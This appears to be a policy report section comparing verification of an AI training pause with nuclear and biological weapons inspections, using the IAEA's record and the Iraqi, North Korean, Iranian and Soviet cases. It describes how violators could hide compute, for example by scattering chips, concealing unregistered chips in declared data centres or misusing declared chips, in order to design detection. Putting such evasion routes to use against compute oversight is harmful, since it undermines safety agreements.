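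Assuming that the sites are independent could cause errors in either direction. The sites might share a supplier or a manager, so that one informant could expose them all. Or inspectors who found 1,000 unreported chips at one site might accept that the company had made a mistake and never look for the other 29. They would not learn the scale of the breach unless serial numbers or purchase records led them to the rest.

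The evidence that scattering chips makes them harder to detect physically is stronger than the evidence that it exposes the project to more potential informants. Koopmanschap and Barten cite missed data centres and ordinary cooling equipment, but nobody has measured how often people at small AI sites would inform. Scattering therefore weakens satellite and power monitoring, and verifiers would have to rely more on a complete chip registry. The problem will grow if training needs less hardware. *Introducing Plan A* warns that an agreement between states that do not trust each other becomes impossible once a dangerous model needs only academic-grade hardware, since anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

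## Diversion and secret sites in nuclear and biological inspections

Nobody has yet inspected data centres to enforce a pause, but nuclear inspectors have dealt with similar problems for more than 50 years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons use their uranium and plutonium only for peaceful purposes, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 created no inspectorate, so its members had to rely on each other's assurances and their own intelligence services.

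### How nuclear inspectors divide the problem

The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists three safeguards objectives for states under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard agreement for NPT members without nuclear weapons. The table pairs each objective with its closest equivalent in a pause.

| What nuclear inspectors look for | Closest equivalent in a pause |
|---|---|
| Diversion of declared material | Registered chips that go missing |
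| Undeclared production or processing at declared facilities | Forbidden training on declared chips; undeclared chips in a declared building |
| Undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state | Undeclared chips at a hidden site |

The word "diversion" has a different meaning in nuclear inspections, where it refers to removing material from peaceful activities. The IAEA calls the secret use of a declared facility "misuse", and gives the example of an operator making undeclared plutonium in a reactor that inspectors already monitor.

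The IAEA's definition of diversion covers removing nuclear material for weapons "or for purposes unknown", so inspectors who find plutonium missing do not have to show where it went. A pause agreement could treat unexplained chip time the same way, and inspectors would then not have to prove that an operator had used it for training.

### Material accounting

Nuclear inspectors check declared material much as an auditor checks a warehouse. The operator records every receipt, shipment and change in stock. Inspectors then test those records by counting containers, weighing them, measuring their radiation and taking samples. For each period they calculate:

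material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts and production − shipments and recorded losses − closing stock

A result near zero suggests that the material is still there. The result can never be exactly zero in a plant that handles powders and liquids, because every measurement has some error. If a plant processed 5,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 0.5%, the error could be 25 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb, so inspectors at such a plant would also need cameras, seals and other checks.

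*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews these methods. For the most sensitive material, IAEA inspectors aim for a 90–95% chance of detecting the loss of one bomb's worth. They check each type of material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. Critics argue that a bomb might need only a half to an eighth as much material as the IAEA assumes.

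Verifiers of a pause would have to make similar choices about quantity and timing. They could treat 80,000 H100s, the number needed for a 180-day run of Grok 4's size, as the counterpart of 8 kg of plutonium. Chips would be easier to count than the material in a plutonium plant, since they come in whole units. But an operator with more chips could finish the run sooner. The 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI held at the end of 2025 could in principle complete it in about eight days, and a tenth of them would need 83 days. Monthly checks might be frequent enough if a pause left a tenth of those chips running, but not if it left nearly all of them on.

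Accounting cannot detect material that was never declared. A state could enrich undeclared uranium at a secret plant while the figures at every declared facility balanced. A chip register likewise cannot reveal chips that were never registered.

### Four hidden programmes

Iraq began a secret uranium enrichment programme in the early 1980s, after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. According to an IAEA account of the first inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, the press had speculated about secret work for years, but there was no hard information. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave the inspectors exceptional powers. On 18 April 1991 Iraq claimed it had nothing to declare, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). In late June Iraqi officials refused inspectors entry to two sites and removed equipment, but photographs strengthened the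 inspectors' suspicion that it was for enrichment. By 4 July, seven weeks after the first inspection began, the team had concluded that the programme existed. Iraq admitted it on 7 July.

Iraq had also secretly produced and separated plutonium in declared facilities. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it planned a crash programme to divert safeguarded uranium. Baker reports that Iraq cancelled the plan when coalition bombing happened to destroy equipment it needed. IAEA inspectors learned of the programme only in August 1995, when Iraq disclosed information it had withheld.

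In 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material, but inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. American intelligence also pointed inspectors to undeclared sites. North Korea refused access to two locations, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board found that it had broken its safeguards agreement. The hidden plutonium dated from before inspections began, so this case resembles a party leaving some of its chips off its first declaration. But unlike plutonium, which carries physical evidence of when it was separated, a chip carries no physical evidence of its past work. The early discovery did not stop North Korea, which later left the NPT and tested a bomb.

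Iran began its enrichment work in the mid-1980s. In 2002, an opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment plant under construction at Natanz, although Baker is persuaded by the argument that US intelligence had already told the IAEA about it. Under an older IAEA rule, a state did not have to describe a new facility until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so Iran could argue that it had been free to build Natanz without reporting it. A pause agreement would have the same gap if owners did not have to register a data centre until they switched it on. In September 2009, Iran disclosed a second enrichment plant, built inside a mountain at Fordow, reportedly because it had learned that Western intelligence knew about the site.

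The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Some plants made ordinary products but could switch to weapons production in wartime. An anthrax leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, but the authorities blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of Biopreparat's weapons work when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. British and American experts visited several institutes in January 1991 and left deeply suspicious, but their hosts had peaceful explanations for the equipment. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

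| Programme | Route | What exposed it | Approximate time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment | Undeclared sites | Inspections after military defeat | Nine years |
| North Korea's plutonium | Material left off the first declaration | Samples and intelligence | Up to three years, but only months after inspections began |
| Iran's enrichment, including Natanz | Undeclared sites | An opposition group and intelligence | 17 years for the programme; one or two for the Natanz plant |
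| Fordow | Undeclared site | Intelligence | At least two years |
| Soviet biological weapons | Misuse of civilian institutes | A defector | 15 years |

Baker looked at the four states where the IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities. Routine accounting found none of these facilities. In North Korea, Iran and Syria, tips from intelligence agencies mainly or entirely prompted the investigations. Iraq was the exception because inspectors had post-war powers there.

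Most of these programmes stayed hidden for far longer than a 180-day training run. The comparison is inexact because Iraq and Iran spent years developing equipment before they could have made a bomb, which gave intelligence agencies more time to detect them. Agencies might not have that time in a pause, when a violator could start with working chips.

The Soviet case also suggests that whistleblowers may be less reliable in a closed state than the illustrative figures used earlier for hidden clusters imply, because each person's chance of informing may be very small. If 10,000 people had understood the programme and each had a 0.1% chance of informing in a given year, someone would almost certainly have exposed it within a year. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, though many may not have known its purpose, and a senior insider defected only after about 15 years.

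### Why Iraq led to the Additional Protocol

IAEA inspectors worked in Iraq throughout the 1980s but missed its secret nuclear programme. Some of the work took place in buildings next to ones they inspected, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. The legal problem was narrower than it first appeared, because Iraq's safeguards agreement, like others of its type, required it to declare all its nuclear material. The negotiators of the standard agreement had also rejected a proposal to limit inspections to the material that states reported. In practice, though, inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and assessed each one separately.

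Baker lists several expert explanations for this gap. Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them, and thought most states would find it too difficult to build a complete nuclear fuel cycle in secret. They also saw wide-ranging inspections as politically unacceptable and had few good methods for finding hidden sites. The agreement allowed special inspections elsewhere, but the IAEA rarely used them because governments expected it to have credible evidence of a violation first.

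The IAEA made some changes under its existing powers, such as evaluating a state's nuclear activities as a whole, but others needed a new agreement. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* describes a five-year effort that led in 1997 to a template for supplementary agreements with individual states. Under an Additional Protocol, a state also reports activities that may involve no nuclear material, including relevant research and the manufacture of centrifuges for enriching uranium. Inspectors can visit a much wider range of places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can take samples almost anywhere in the country to resolve a suspicion.

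The template for the Additional Protocol was approved six years after the discovery in Iraq. Each state then had to accept it separately, and many had still not done so by 2023. A one- or two-year pause would end before a comparable reform took effect, so its inspectors would need powers to investigate undeclared sites from the first day. They would also need information about where to look. The Additional Protocol allowed inspectors to follow up tips from intelligence agencies, but they still needed the tips.

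### What Baker carries over to AI chips

Baker is cautiously optimistic about rules on large-scale AI training. States have accepted inspectors near centrifuges and missiles, and in some inspections a soft cover let visitors count warheads without seeing their design. Baker argues that AI companies' worries about trade secrets would also be manageable if engineers developed secure and affordable ways to check what chips do. Baker's optimism also depends on having a limited inspection system that states can expand quickly when they have the political will.

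Nuclear inspections expanded gradually, covering first research reactors, then all declared facilities, and only in the 1990s undeclared ones. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Those who want a pause to be possible at short notice would therefore have reason to start registering and inspecting chips before a pause begins.

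The cost of inspecting large sites seems manageable. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, nearly six times the 500 visits assumed earlier for an AI inspectorate. That would be enough to visit every data centre above 10 MW at least twice a year.

Baker also describes how verifiers could combine chip registries, factory monitoring and challenge inspections to find undeclared chips. Baker warns that undeclared chips might be hidden in a declared data centre, either among registered chips or in rooms that supposedly contain none. Inspectors would need to count the chips in the server rooms, check that the other rooms contain none, and watch the exits so that nobody could move equipment during the visit.

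The random check of registered chips described earlier would miss this violation, so a site could pass it while holding thousands of extra chips. To learn whether all the chips present are registered, inspectors have to pick chips from the racks and look them up in the register. Iraq had secret buildings beside inspected ones, which shows that inspectors can be familiar with a site without knowing everything on it.

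### What Harack and colleagues add

Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that AI agreements resembling earlier ones, such as those on sharing sensitive technology, are about as verifiable as those were. They argue that rules about what a data centre computes pose a fundamentally new problem, because one state cannot reliably observe another's computations from outside. Satellites and intelligence can give a broad picture of a country's investment in chips and power, but checking the computation requires the operator's cooperation.

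They think states could not yet verify such rules but probably could after about five years of serious effort. One of their designs would put simple verification devices in data centres and send sensitive checks to a separate data centre that both sides had verified. This kind of investment has a precedent from towards the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the range of agreements that governments could consider and eventually made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

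Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that verification will be difficult, including that developers will be able to train large models across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. The threefold hardware penalty for scattering chips, used in the earlier calculations, would then almost disappear, and inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Nuclear inspections are a less reassuring precedent here, because a useful enrichment plant may be harder to divide among ordinary buildings than a collection of chips.

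### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Undeclared chips are fairly comparable to nuclear material, since both can be counted or measured and a violator has to obtain them from somewhere. Verifiers of a pause may have an advantage, because, as Baker notes, a few companies dominate the supply of high-end chips, while uranium and the equipment to process it come from more varied sources. But inspectors can detect the radiation that uranium and plutonium emit, and a chip that is switched off emits no similar signal.

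The comparison is weaker for diversion. Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth and analyse in a laboratory. The IAEA used this method to find processed uranium at three suspected sites in Iran. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. A chip used to train a forbidden model last month looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions.

In this respect a chip is more like the fermenter in a vaccine factory than a quantity of uranium. The same fermenter can grow organisms for a vaccine or a weapon. Biological work leaves genetic traces, but a vaccine laboratory may have a lawful reason to keep a dangerous organism, so finding it may not show what the laboratory was doing. The experts who visited Biopreparat had this difficulty, and inspectors at a declared data centre would too if they could only look at the machines and talk to the staff.

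Unlike the Biopreparat visitors, AI inspectors could arrange in advance for the machines to record evidence that auditors can check by replay. Auditors would rerun a past computation and compare it with a sealed record, which is impossible with a past fermentation. The Soviet case is therefore a good guide to a pause that relies on declarations and site visits, but not to one with working taps and replay.

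A model trained in violation of the pause would also be harder to control than plutonium. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, seal it and account for every later movement. A model is a file that its owner can copy, so finding the cluster after training would not show where all the copies had gone. Late discovery would therefore be less useful in a pause than in a nuclear programme that had not yet built a bomb.

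### Counting only the programmes that came to light

The historical cases show how people have discovered cheating, but they cannot show how often cheating succeeds, because nobody can count the programmes that remain secret. Four exposed programmes imply about five in total if investigators expose 80% of programmes, but about 20 if they expose only 20%. The times in the table have a similar bias, because undiscovered programmes have no exposure date to include.

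The most encouraging part of the nuclear record is that Baker found no known case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Material accounting may have deterred diversion so well that states wanting a bomb chose secret sites instead. If so, strong checks on declared compute would make undeclared chips more attractive. But the record would look the same if a few diversions had succeeded undetected.

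The Additional Protocol has a short record as well. Baker knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret fuel-cycle facility while one was in force. The nearest case is Iran, where inspectors detected some undeclared activity but could not establish the details. So although the protocol has no known failures, it has rarely been tested. In 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with both types of agreement for undeclared material or activities.

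Baker gives two reasons to think that few successful nuclear weapons programmes remain unknown. A state that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know it has one, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. The first reason did not apply to the Soviet biological programme, which had to stay secret because the convention had banned such weapons altogether. It might not apply to a forbidden AI model either, since a state could use one for research or espionage without revealing it. Years without a known violation would therefore be weaker evidence of compliance in a pause than under nuclear inspections.
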